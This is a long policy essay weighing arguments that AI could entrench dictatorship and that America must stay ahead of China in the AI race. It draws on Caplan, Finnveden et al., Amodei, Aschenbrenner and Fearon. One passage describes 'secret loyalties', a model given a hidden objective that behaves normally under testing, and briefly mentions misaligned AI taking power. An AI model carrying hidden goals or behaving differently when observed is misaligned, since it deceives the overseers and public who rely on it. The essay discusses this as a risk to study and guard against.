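
Technology could also solve the succession problem. Caplan put little weight on surveillance, because the regimes had already suppressed dissidents without much of it. Secret sceptics within the party were a greater danger to them, and brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify such people. Drugs might make people docile. Life extension could mean that the leader never needed a successor. Caplan admitted that past technology had often worked against such regimes, as when photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the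 Iron Curtain to organise.

He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate fell to 3% if cheap genetic screening for personality arrived and parents remained free to use it as they wished, and rose to 10% if governments regulated it extensively. The number of countries made a much bigger difference. He put the risk at 0.1% if that number did not fall over the thousand years, and at 25% if it fell to one.

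Caplan called this guesswork, so the 5% figure is weak evidence. Spread evenly over ten centuries, it comes to about half a percentage point per century. The gap between 0.1% and 25% is more informative, because it shows that he thought free countries protect the world from permanent tyranny by continuing to exist where others can see them. On that view, the United States needs to stay free, prosperous and safe from conquest, which is a more modest aim than keeping China behind.

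A hawk can reply that AI might let one country conquer or dominate the rest, so a country must stay ahead to be safe from conquest. Bostrom put a version of this argument to Caplan, who thought it highly implausible that the first country to make such a breakthrough could keep it to itself for long enough. If Caplan was wrong, the history he cites supports the hawks. But he also feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would become the excuse for a world government, which gives the hawks' opponents a reason to be cautious about any global authority over AI.

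### How AI could keep a regime stable

AI is only a small part of Caplan's chapter, but it is central to *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that the research organisation Forethought hosts and dates to October 2022. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

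The first step is to preserve the goals. Written constitutions don't do this well, because later readers have to guess how the founders would have decided cases they never imagined. With AGI, a regime could store an entire artificial mind that understood the founders' wishes and consult a fresh copy whenever a hard case arose. Digital storage also allows almost perfect copying. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point, a majority will be wrong there only about 0.03% of the time, or about 0.001% with five copies. Keeping the copies in different parts of the world would protect them against local disasters.

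The regime then has to get its wishes carried out. Every past ruler has depended on soldiers, police and officials with their own desires, and many governments have fallen because such people launched a coup or did not stop one. AI systems could do this work without competing goals of their own, if their designers had learned to give them the intended goals. A cautious regime could test the systems in simulated crises, reset them often to a state it trusted, and have other AI systems supervise them.

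Last, the institution must keep outsiders from interfering. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume here that it already has uncontested economic and military dominance. It could then produce enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber any opposition, and watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or becoming a rival power.

No government has lasted anything like a million years, but the paper argues that AGI could remove or weaken the forces that ended past governments, which were invasion, leaders' deaths, rebellion and changes in values caused by new technology. This is a good reply, but its evidence on the importance of leaders' deaths is mixed. Caplan thought succession was the main source of change in the communist states, while an analysis by Anders Sandberg that the paper cites suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years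 longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, replacing human enforcers would do more to prolong a dictatorship than keeping the dictator alive.

The technical case also has a weak point. Majority voting corrects errors only when they are independent, and copies of one AI system may all misunderstand the founders' wishes in the same way. The paper's proposed remedies include giving the copies different backgrounds and information, or forbidding research that might change the regime's values. The paper expresses more confidence about storage and defence than about keeping AI goals steady, and particular confidence that a civilisation willing to stagnate could stay stable on Earth for millions of years.

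The paper argues that all this is possible but includes little about how likely anyone is to do it. The argument also depends on two large conditions. Somebody must first dominate the world, or persuade most of its major powers to set up the institution together, and people must be able to control AGI. If they can't, misaligned AI systems would probably rule instead, according to the paper, so no human dictator would benefit. The paper therefore gives good support to the view that authoritarian lock-in could last, but none to the view that Beijing is on course to achieve it. The same methods could also preserve liberal democracy or basic human rights.

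### Amodei's warning

The most prominent recent statement of this fear is in Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He then considers what would happen if an existing government owned it.

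Amodei describes four tools that such a government would have. Swarms of armed drones could defeat foreign armies and follow the country's own citizens. Surveillance systems could read everyone's communications and detect disloyalty before it spread. Personal AI companions could shape people's opinions over months or years, and an AI strategist could plan how to use the other three. Like Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Amodei thinks that present-day autocracies are limited by their need for human enforcers, who will refuse to do some things to other people, and that machines would remove this limit.

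Amodei disagrees with Caplan about surveillance, and is probably right about the technology he has in mind. Caplan was thinking of cameras that catch dissidents. An AI system that could interpret billions of conversations might also catch officials with doubts, whom Caplan considered the real threat to a regime. Amodei also denies that a balance of power would be enough to keep people free. Several powers might each have advanced AI and be unable to conquer the others, while each permanently repressed its own population.

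Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears. He calls China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported, says it is the country most likely to overtake America. China also has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, which it has already used to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He denies any hostility towards China and says that Chinese people would be the most likely victims. Democracies with advanced AI come second, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the usual checks on turning its army or spies against its own citizens. Undemocratic countries with large data centres come third.

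AI companies are fourth on Amodei's list. They control data centres, train the most advanced models and understand them best, and some of them reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. Axios quotes Amodei as finding it "somewhat awkward" to say this as the head of an AI company. He says a company could use its products to brainwash its customers, though it would lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what it would need to do would be illegal.

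Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, and his essay goes on to call for a ban on selling them chips. His fear may well be sincere, but the ban would also hold back his competitors. The passage on AI companies is some evidence of good faith, since he invites scrutiny of his own business there. It also shows that his premise applies beyond China. If the danger comes from anyone who controls enough powerful AI, then keeping China behind, which is the conclusion people usually draw, deals with only one of the four dangers on his list.

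### How bad would a future led by Beijing be?

The word "authoritarian" is too broad to show how bad Chinese control of AI would be. Juan Linz, a scholar of political regimes, began to speak of authoritarianism because most undemocratic governments resembled Franco's Spain more than Stalin's Russia, according to a guest on the political scientist Yascha Mounk's site. The guest conceded that the term has since come to cover every regime that is not a democracy. The horrors Caplan describes are those of totalitarian states, and he wrote in 2008 that China had "clearly evolved from totalitarian to authoritarian" after Mao.

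This is a problem for premise 1, which needs a regime that is both terrible and durable. In Caplan's account, the most terrible regimes were less durable than milder ones. Many authoritarian governments can let their people have contact with foreigners because they provide reasonable prosperity and happiness, which makes comparison with other countries only mildly discouraging. In a later Econlib post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan added that dictators who come after the founding generation are generally a big improvement, because revolutions select for fanatics while stable regimes attract cautious careerists.

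Most people in China today live far better than their grandparents did under Mao. Someone who imagines the present system lasting a million years, with growing wealth and better medicine, might reasonably see a serious loss of freedom in a world still well worth having, whereas extinction would leave nothing. Caplan also believed that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used the rest to try to change human nature. A government that wanted only to keep power, and had machines to guarantee it, might have little reason to terrorise anybody.

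The best reply is that we shouldn't judge an all-powerful regime by how it behaves while it is still constrained. China's rulers have needed foreign trade, competent officials and police willing to follow orders, and each generation of leaders has had to give way to another. AI might remove all of these constraints. Caplan's description of China also predates Xi Jinping's taking power in 2012, and it does not cover the mass repression of Uyghurs that Amodei cites. The party that oversaw China's recovery also ruled during the Great Leap Forward, when about 30 million people starved. If no one could remove the government, one bad leader could do permanent damage.

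That reply shows that something terrible could happen, but not that it is likely. We can make *h* reflect how likely each outcome is. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a free future is worth 1. Suppose also that a world under permanent Chinese leadership has a 90% chance of being a prosperous dictatorship, worth 0.7, and a 10% chance of being a tyranny so bad that it is worth 0. Its expected value is 0.63, so *h* is 0.37. A policy that raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then have to lower the risk of lock-in by at least 2.7 points to be worthwhile.

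These numbers are only illustrations, and changing them can change *h* a lot. Caplan wondered whether an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If so, the tyranny should have a negative value, and *h* could rise above 1. But if the regime had an even chance of giving way to a free society within a few centuries, a longtermist would roughly halve *h*, because a few centuries are a tiny part of a million years.

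The value of 0.7 for a prosperous dictatorship is the hardest number to defend. Many longtermists would choose a lower one. They could argue that a society without open argument would stop correcting its moral errors, and that over such a long time those errors would do far more harm than censorship does now. Others would choose a higher one, because what most people want from life, such as family, health, friends and interesting work, does not depend on elections. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this. *Democratising Risk*, an essay on how scholars study existential risk, argues that they should acknowledge their moral assumptions openly. Hawks seldom state their assumption about the value of a comfortable life without political freedom.

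How far the regime's power would reach also matters. Most Western writing about Chinese lock-in assumes rule over the whole world. A dictatorship that became permanent only within China would be a disaster for about a sixth of humanity but would leave the rest free to build something better. Amodei's remark about a world divided into spheres suggests this is a real possibility. American chip policy would do least for the long-term future in this case, unless people in the other spheres were also in danger.

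### Would American control be reliably better?

Hawks compare a Chinese-led future with an American-led one, so premise 1 matters to them only if the American future would be better. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, has criticised people for taking this for granted. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) quotes the institute as saying that people commonly justify the urgency of beating China by the "nationalist assumption" that America would build better values into its technology.

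Calling the assumption "nationalist" understates the case for it. Americans can vote out their government, sue it and criticise it in print. These freedoms help a country notice and reverse its mistakes, which people would need to be able to do after handing great power to AI. A party that allows no opposition already holds much of the power it would need for permanent rule, while an American president who wanted the same would still have to defeat Congress, the courts, the states and the press.

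But those protections depend partly on people's willingness to refuse orders, and AI could weaken them. Coups have always needed many people to seize broadcasting stations, arrest legislators and hold off loyal troops, and they often fail because too few will do it. If AI systems ran the drones, the communications and much of the civil service, a small group that controlled those systems might need hardly anyone else.

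*Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post that draws on 2025 work by Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, lists "secret loyalties" as one route to an AI-enabled coup. In this scenario, a person with access to a model's training gives it a hidden objective that favours him. The model behaves normally in tests and ordinary use, so a government or army might adopt it widely before discovering its hidden objective. It would be simpler for a head of state to order openly that military AI systems obey him personally. Those systems would lack a human officer's habit of asking whether an order was lawful. The post also names stronger surveillance as a route to totalitarian rule, along with AI that faithfully serves bad values.

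None of these routes requires a foreign enemy or a country that is already authoritarian. Whoever gained power this way in the United States might also control the world's most advanced AI, so an American lead would make a successful coup there more dangerous to everyone else. Amodei seems to accept much of this. He wants democracies to use AI for defence but to forbid its use for mass surveillance and propaganda against their own people, and he worries about having too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army.

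A defender of American leadership can answer that a democracy can guard against a coup. Davidson and colleagues propose audits to find secretly loyal AI systems, and legislators could require several people in different branches of government to approve the use of autonomous weapons. Journalists and employees can expose a plot in a country that protects them when they speak. Outsiders would find it much harder to audit the loyalties of the Chinese state's systems, where loyalty to the party is the official aim. This answer is persuasive about what a democracy could do, but how much safety it gives depends on whether Congress and the companies adopt such measures before the systems are widely used.

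So American control is probably better, though not reliably so, and the difference is smaller than hawks imply when they compare Chinese rule with an ideal. In the earlier illustration, a Chinese-led future was worth 0.63. If an American-led future also had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a tyranny worth 0, and would otherwise be free, it would be worth 0.9, and the gain from American rather than Chinese leadership would fall from 0.37 to 0.27. The gain would shrink further if the policy that secured American leadership made a coup at home more likely. A crash programme that put the most powerful AI under one agency and a single chain of command could easily do that, whereas limits on chip exports would leave control of American AI as dispersed as before.

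## Would a lead in AI give one country lasting dominance?

Premise 2 of the case for a hard line on China is that a lead in AI could give one country lasting dominance, though leads in technology usually don't. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but this did not give it control over Moscow. Anyone who expects AI to be different would need to explain why the leading country would pull away before the others caught up.

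In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a project's chance of getting a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate every rival, depends heavily on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, one project would probably finish before the next had started. If it took decades, several projects would make the transition at the same time and could keep one another in check. *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races*, an online post about proposals for a national AI project, coins the term "DSA-AI" for AI that might give its owner such an advantage. Nuclear and biological weapons can also set off arms races, but people don't expect them to guarantee control of the world.

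### How a small lead could grow

The argument relies on AI systems doing AI research. Suppose two countries are following the same path, six months apart. The leader builds an AI system that makes research go ten times faster, and the follower needs another six months to build one like it. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. Once the follower builds its own system and speeds up by the same amount, the gap stops growing, but by then it is ten times as large.

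The gap at that point equals the speed-up multiplied by the time the follower needs to match that speed-up. The table shows this gap in months or years of progress at the ordinary pace.

| Speed-up in the leader's research | Follower needs six months to match it | Follower needs one month to match it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 1 month |
| 2 times | 1 year | 2 months |
| 10 times | 5 years | 10 months |
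| 50 times | 25 years | about 4 years |

A six-month lead in AI could become an enormous advantage or a modest one, depending on how much AI speeds up research and how well the leader keeps its secrets. A country that is behind might catch up in one month by stealing a copy of the leader's system.

The speed-up also has to last. Suppose the tenfold pace holds for only three months, until researchers run short of chips or good ideas, and then drops back to normal. After six months the leader is 33 months' worth of progress ahead. The follower then has its own three-month burst, which cuts the gap back to six months. In that case the leader has a large advantage for well under a year, and it would have to attack or coerce its rival during that time to make its dominance last.

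### Is AI research speeding itself up?

In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Rendall and colleagues say we are arguably seeing the early stages of an intelligence explosion, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies. They also describe two slower feedback loops. AI could help to design and manufacture better chips, and better AI attracts more investment to pay for further research.

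AI that does 90% of the programming would not by itself make research ten times faster, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run on scarce chips and work out what the results mean. If programming takes half of their time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if programming took no time, the pace would only double. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over much of the other work and get more out of each experiment.

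A speed-up also widens the gap only if the follower lacks it. If both countries get equally good coding agents at the same time, the leader is still ahead by what used to be six months of progress, but the follower can now make that progress in less time.

Many researchers expect much faster progress once AI is more capable. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think a decade will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress unless countries agree to slow down. These forecasts concern AI that may not exist yet. Rendall and colleagues also point readers to sceptics, including the philosopher David Thorstad.

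Amodei himself wrote in an October 2024 footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would probably be used to build better AI, but that this would matter less than people might imagine. He thought that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and that other limits on progress would eventually matter more.

### What Aschenbrenner and Amodei want from Washington

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the China section of "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence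 could be as decisive. He expects that billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

That is a little more than the tenfold speed-up in the example. At ten times the ordinary pace, a country would need a lead of two or three years to open a gap as wide as the one in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would open that gap only if research went at least 40 times faster than usual. Aschenbrenner says that "mere months" might be enough, but for a different reason. A few months could separate AI about as capable as people from substantially more capable AI, which might shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone.

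But the Gulf War is a poor example of lasting dominance, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead, because a two-month lead would leave no time for safety work. He asks Washington to protect AI companies against spies and to ensure that the largest computing clusters are built in the United States, not in dictatorships that offer easy money. He also wants the companies to work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He praises the chip controls but calls an early treaty with China "fanciful", since either side could break it and race ahead.

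Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return it would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that America would not interfere in its affairs. That guarantee is hard to reconcile with his fear of permanent dictatorship, because although the deal would protect other countries from Beijing, the Communist Party could still use AI to make its rule at home permanent.

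Amodei's "entente" of democracies would scale up quickly, secure its own supply of chips, deny chips to its rivals, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support, until its adversaries were isolated and better off giving up the contest and taking the same offer. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

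He says even a temporary advantage would be worth having, and claims only that democracies "may be able to" make it durable. His plan therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but the alliance must keep its rivals short of chips. If self-improving AI has only a modest effect, as he expected in 2024, nothing else in the plan would stop a well-supplied rival from catching up. Aschenbrenner was less confident that restricting chips would work. He thought China could make good enough chips itself and build power stations faster than the United States, so he put more weight on stopping theft.

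Both plans also assume that China cannot match the effort. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei that an entente would virtually guarantee a similar Chinese push. The democracies might then spend a great deal and end up no further ahead. Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, objects that Amodei divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because smaller members would have to trust the United States with most of the entente's military power.

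### Can the leader keep its lead?

Theft is the most direct way to close the gap, and Aschenbrenner takes it more seriously than many of his critics do. According to course material from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about security. Two months later, he wrote that China could easily infiltrate American AI companies. He thought someone could pass on the key research ideas in an hour-long call, and that a spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model. China could then start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, might finish first.

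Rendall and colleagues report that others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. That may be right, since a government that believed a model would decide its future would go to extraordinary lengths to steal it. Aschenbrenner's answer is better security, and his argument for a lasting lead fails without it. But a country that stole a model would also need chips to run it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country's power will depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. If a country with a tenth of the leader's chips stole an automated researcher, it could run only about a tenth as many copies, so the theft would shrink the lead without removing it.

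New ideas also have to reach factories and armies. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggests that AI might lower production costs and make the economy grow, so that the winner of the race could spend more on its armed forces, while AI also improved their weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) wrote for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon expects this process to be slow. Even if AGI produced a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, he argues, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small decisions and train soldiers to use the swarm, and they would disagree at every stage about costs and priorities.

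Aschenbrenner replies that robots would do the work. Robot factories could build more robot factories, and the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. Robots could end the labour shortage, but someone would still have to approve the sites, supply the materials and decide what to build. His better reply is that some weapons need no factories. Attackers can devise and launch a cyberattack in days, so the objection that adoption is slow applies less to sudden disruption of an enemy's networks than to conquest by an army of drones.

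Slow adoption also makes it hard to say who is ahead. A country might have the best model but only the second-best army, or fewer chips but more factories able to use AI. When Aschenbrenner writes of a two-year lead, he seems to mean progress towards superintelligence. Analysts also express the gap between American and Chinese models in months, but they are comparing the models' measured ability, which may be a poor guide to which country could turn AI into military power first.

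Governments may misjudge even the gap between models. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the American lead for safety work. A president who thought the country was two years ahead when it was only two months ahead might slow down and lose the lead. One who made the opposite mistake would skip safety work that the country had time to do.

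### Would rivals let one country pull away?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could be overwhelming. They compare a country that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they think an open attempt to gain such power would provoke sabotage. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. Davis had accused Eric Schmidt of pushing Washington into a harder line on China.

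"Superintelligence Strategy" distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals with something like a devastating cyberweapon, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that fear too, perhaps because AI had found every submarine or built a reliable missile shield, and would leave other countries at its mercy.

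A rival would have reason to fear such a project because its owners might either lose control of their AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, which would let them dominate everyone else. The rival might therefore disrupt the AI's training with covert cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

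They therefore advise Washington to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to avoid a panic. They still want the United States to compete, in part by making advanced chips at home in case it loses access to Taiwan's. They also want strict controls to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states.

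*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither China nor the United States could credibly threaten to attack the other's AI projects, because neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues share some of these doubts, since they find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think a government might take that risk if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

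The objections are strong against the claim that MAIM would reliably prevent a monopoly, but weaker against the claim that sabotage could undermine one. A covert attack that set the leader back three months would halve a six-month lead. Aschenbrenner himself expects countries to be strongly tempted to disable each other's computing clusters before one of them gains a permanent lead. He hopes that the offer of a deal would keep China from trying. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, his framing of AI as a matter of national survival makes this dangerous world more likely. A Chinese official who believed his claim about "mere months" would have a reason to act early.

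### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Aschenbrenner thinks a country a couple of years ahead in AI could destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they were used. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and mouse-sized drones could slip across borders and sabotage missiles. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived.

Fearon doubts all of this, and he means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as AGI. He says nuclear weapons changed international politics because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. The enormous economic growth that AI might bring would not change this, since the United States is already vastly richer than North Korea and still cannot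 safely remove its government.

To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's weapons or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation, so a leader would be risking the country's cities without being able to check the odds. If the strike had 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of success, all of them would succeed only about 37% of the time.

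The defender can also make the task harder by adding decoys, moving its launchers at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If AI made it possible to find submarines anywhere in the ocean, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A country that faced a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's territory. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has already worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid them.

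Aschenbrenner's side can answer that countermeasures take time. If the leader completes decades of weapons research in two years, the defender may still be building decoys when the new weapons arrive. Fearon accepts that speed could matter. In a conflict over Taiwan, better targeting might help China knock out American forces in the region early on, and a sudden advantage in cyberwarfare could help any attacker for a while. But many of the countermeasures he describes are cheap and use old technology, and the leader would also need time to manufacture its new weapons and train people to use them.

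Fearon doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues' more basic reply is that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, just as people who knew nothing of viruses still died of them. Speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

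Fearon partly anticipated this. He argues that if we assume AI could have any power the laws of physics permit, racing to get it first makes little sense, because no system of checks would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. Hawks who want a lasting American lead therefore need AI to be powerful enough to overcome every Chinese countermeasure but still safe in the hands of an American president.

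Fearon's chapter concludes that fear of China getting AGI first gives little reason for costly or extreme policies. RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which lists Open Philanthropy among its funders, helped commission the chapter. This complicates the idea that longtermist money buys support for a race.

Fearon's argument makes it less likely that one country would rule all the others. It does not refute Premise 2, which requires only that a lead *could* bring lasting dominance. A Chinese government with a large lead in AI might take Taiwan, dominate countries that had neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable protector, and make its rule at home permanent. It would still have great difficulty imposing that rule on the United States. If a longtermist counts only worldwide lock-in, this lowers *L*, the amount by which tougher policy reduces the chance of lock-in. If permanent tyranny over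 part of the world counts too, *L* could be larger, but *h* would be smaller, because part of humanity would remain free.

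## Is China racing to superintelligence, and who says that it is?

Premise 3 of the case for a hard line is that China might take the lead in AI. American executives and politicians often go further and say that China is already racing the United States to AGI or superintelligence. People use the phrase "AI race" for competing in AI, wanting to lead in it, and racing to superintelligence, which are different things. Two countries compete if their companies sell rival products. A government wants to lead if it hopes to have the best researchers and the biggest industry, as governments do with cars or batteries. It is racing to superintelligence only if it is trying to be the first to build AI far beyond human ability so that it can dominate its rivals.

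China competes in AI and openly wants to lead. The dispute is about whether it is racing to superintelligence. Premise 3 can be true even if China isn't racing, because a country may take the lead without seeking dominance, for example if its companies find a cheaper method or the leader makes mistakes. But a country is less likely to get there first if it isn't trying to, and a crash programme to build AGI is hard to justify without a rival close behind.

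### What Beijing has said it wants

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national plan for AI. It wanted Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level by 2030 and China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation. Transformer reports that American defence circles noticed at once. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

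The State Council's plan had a more ordinary economic target, an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030. In 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely put that at about $190 billion. By then, market analysts were forecasting $155 billion for China in 2030 and $224 billion for the United States. If Chinese planners had expected AGI by 2030, they would surely have aimed higher, since some forecasters think AGI could more than double output per person in a single year.

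But the State Council wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT, and most people who follow AI have since changed their minds about what it might soon do, so later documents are better evidence. The fullest statement of China's present strategy is the AI+ Initiative, which Transformer reports doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it aims to get a technology into every industry, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and deal with China's demographic problems. In the People's Daily, the party newspaper, China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

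The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI, committing China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious, and notes that the usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than a specific endpoint. This reading seems right, though the plan still puts AGI among the state's interests in a way that the AI+ Initiative did not.

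The Chinese government's actions are better evidence of its aims than its vocabulary. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, says the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. The party has made no concerted move to bring the country's compute under central control, which a serious state effort to build AGI by the American method would require. The Wire China likewise found no signs of major investment in a "Manhattan-type" project. It describes economic reforms since 2024, including an April 2025 law to protect private business, that point towards less state control.

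This is good evidence that the Chinese state is not running its own AGI programme, but weaker evidence about whether Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. The US government has not pooled the country's compute either, yet American companies are trying to build AGI.

### What Chinese laboratories want

The heads of some Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, have said they are aiming for AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta among the established technology companies now explicitly pursuing superintelligence. It cites a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective.

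Chinese AI developers have much less money to spend than American ones. According to Transformer, Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba can pay for research out of its own revenue, but the overall gap is large. Kyle Chan of Brookings says that while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI, Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, getting AI into use and connecting it to machines.

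Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts the usual Silicon Valley view that training larger language models with more compute will get there. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. If they are right, China's factories and robots could matter more than its shortage of chips, and Americans who track progress by the size of data centres would be using the wrong measure.

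Hawks can fairly point out that some of this restraint may be involuntary. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Laboratories that avoid this strategy because they lack chips and capital might adopt it once they have more.

Many Chinese developers also let anyone download their models. A company that expected its next model to help its country dominate the world would have a strong reason to keep that model secret. But a company in second place might give models away to win users, then stop once it was ahead. So this too is evidence about the present more than the future.

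### Signs that China could start

Amadori and colleagues see early signs of official interest. The Chinese government announced a one-trillion-yuan investment in AI and robotics and reportedly warned leading AI figures against travelling to the United States.

The investment could easily be part of Beijing's publicly stated industrial policy, especially since it covers robotics. The travel warning is more suggestive, because governments guard their scientists when they think the scientists' knowledge has strategic value. According to the reports, officials feared that Americans might press the scientists for secrets or detain them as bargaining chips. But Beijing had reason to fear this even if it had no interest in superintelligence, because Canada had arrested a senior Huawei executive at America's request in 2018.

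In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They reasoned that neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They cite an October 2025 NBC News report, headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence", as a contrary sign. They think Beijing may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe Washington is racing.

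On 9 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China if the US government took 25% of the proceeds (Babic and Wong 2026). Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either.

China could have a secret superintelligence programme. A small one might escape notice, but one big enough to overtake the American laboratories would need enormous numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and many of the country's best researchers. We would expect to see companies hand over data centres and stop releasing their best models for download, and prominent scientists stop publishing.

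### What Chinese scientists and officials say about extreme risk

If Chinese leaders thought superintelligence might escape human control, they would have a reason not to rush towards it. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements on such dangers from the US and China. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and prioritized statements by government officials and senior scientists likely to advise them.

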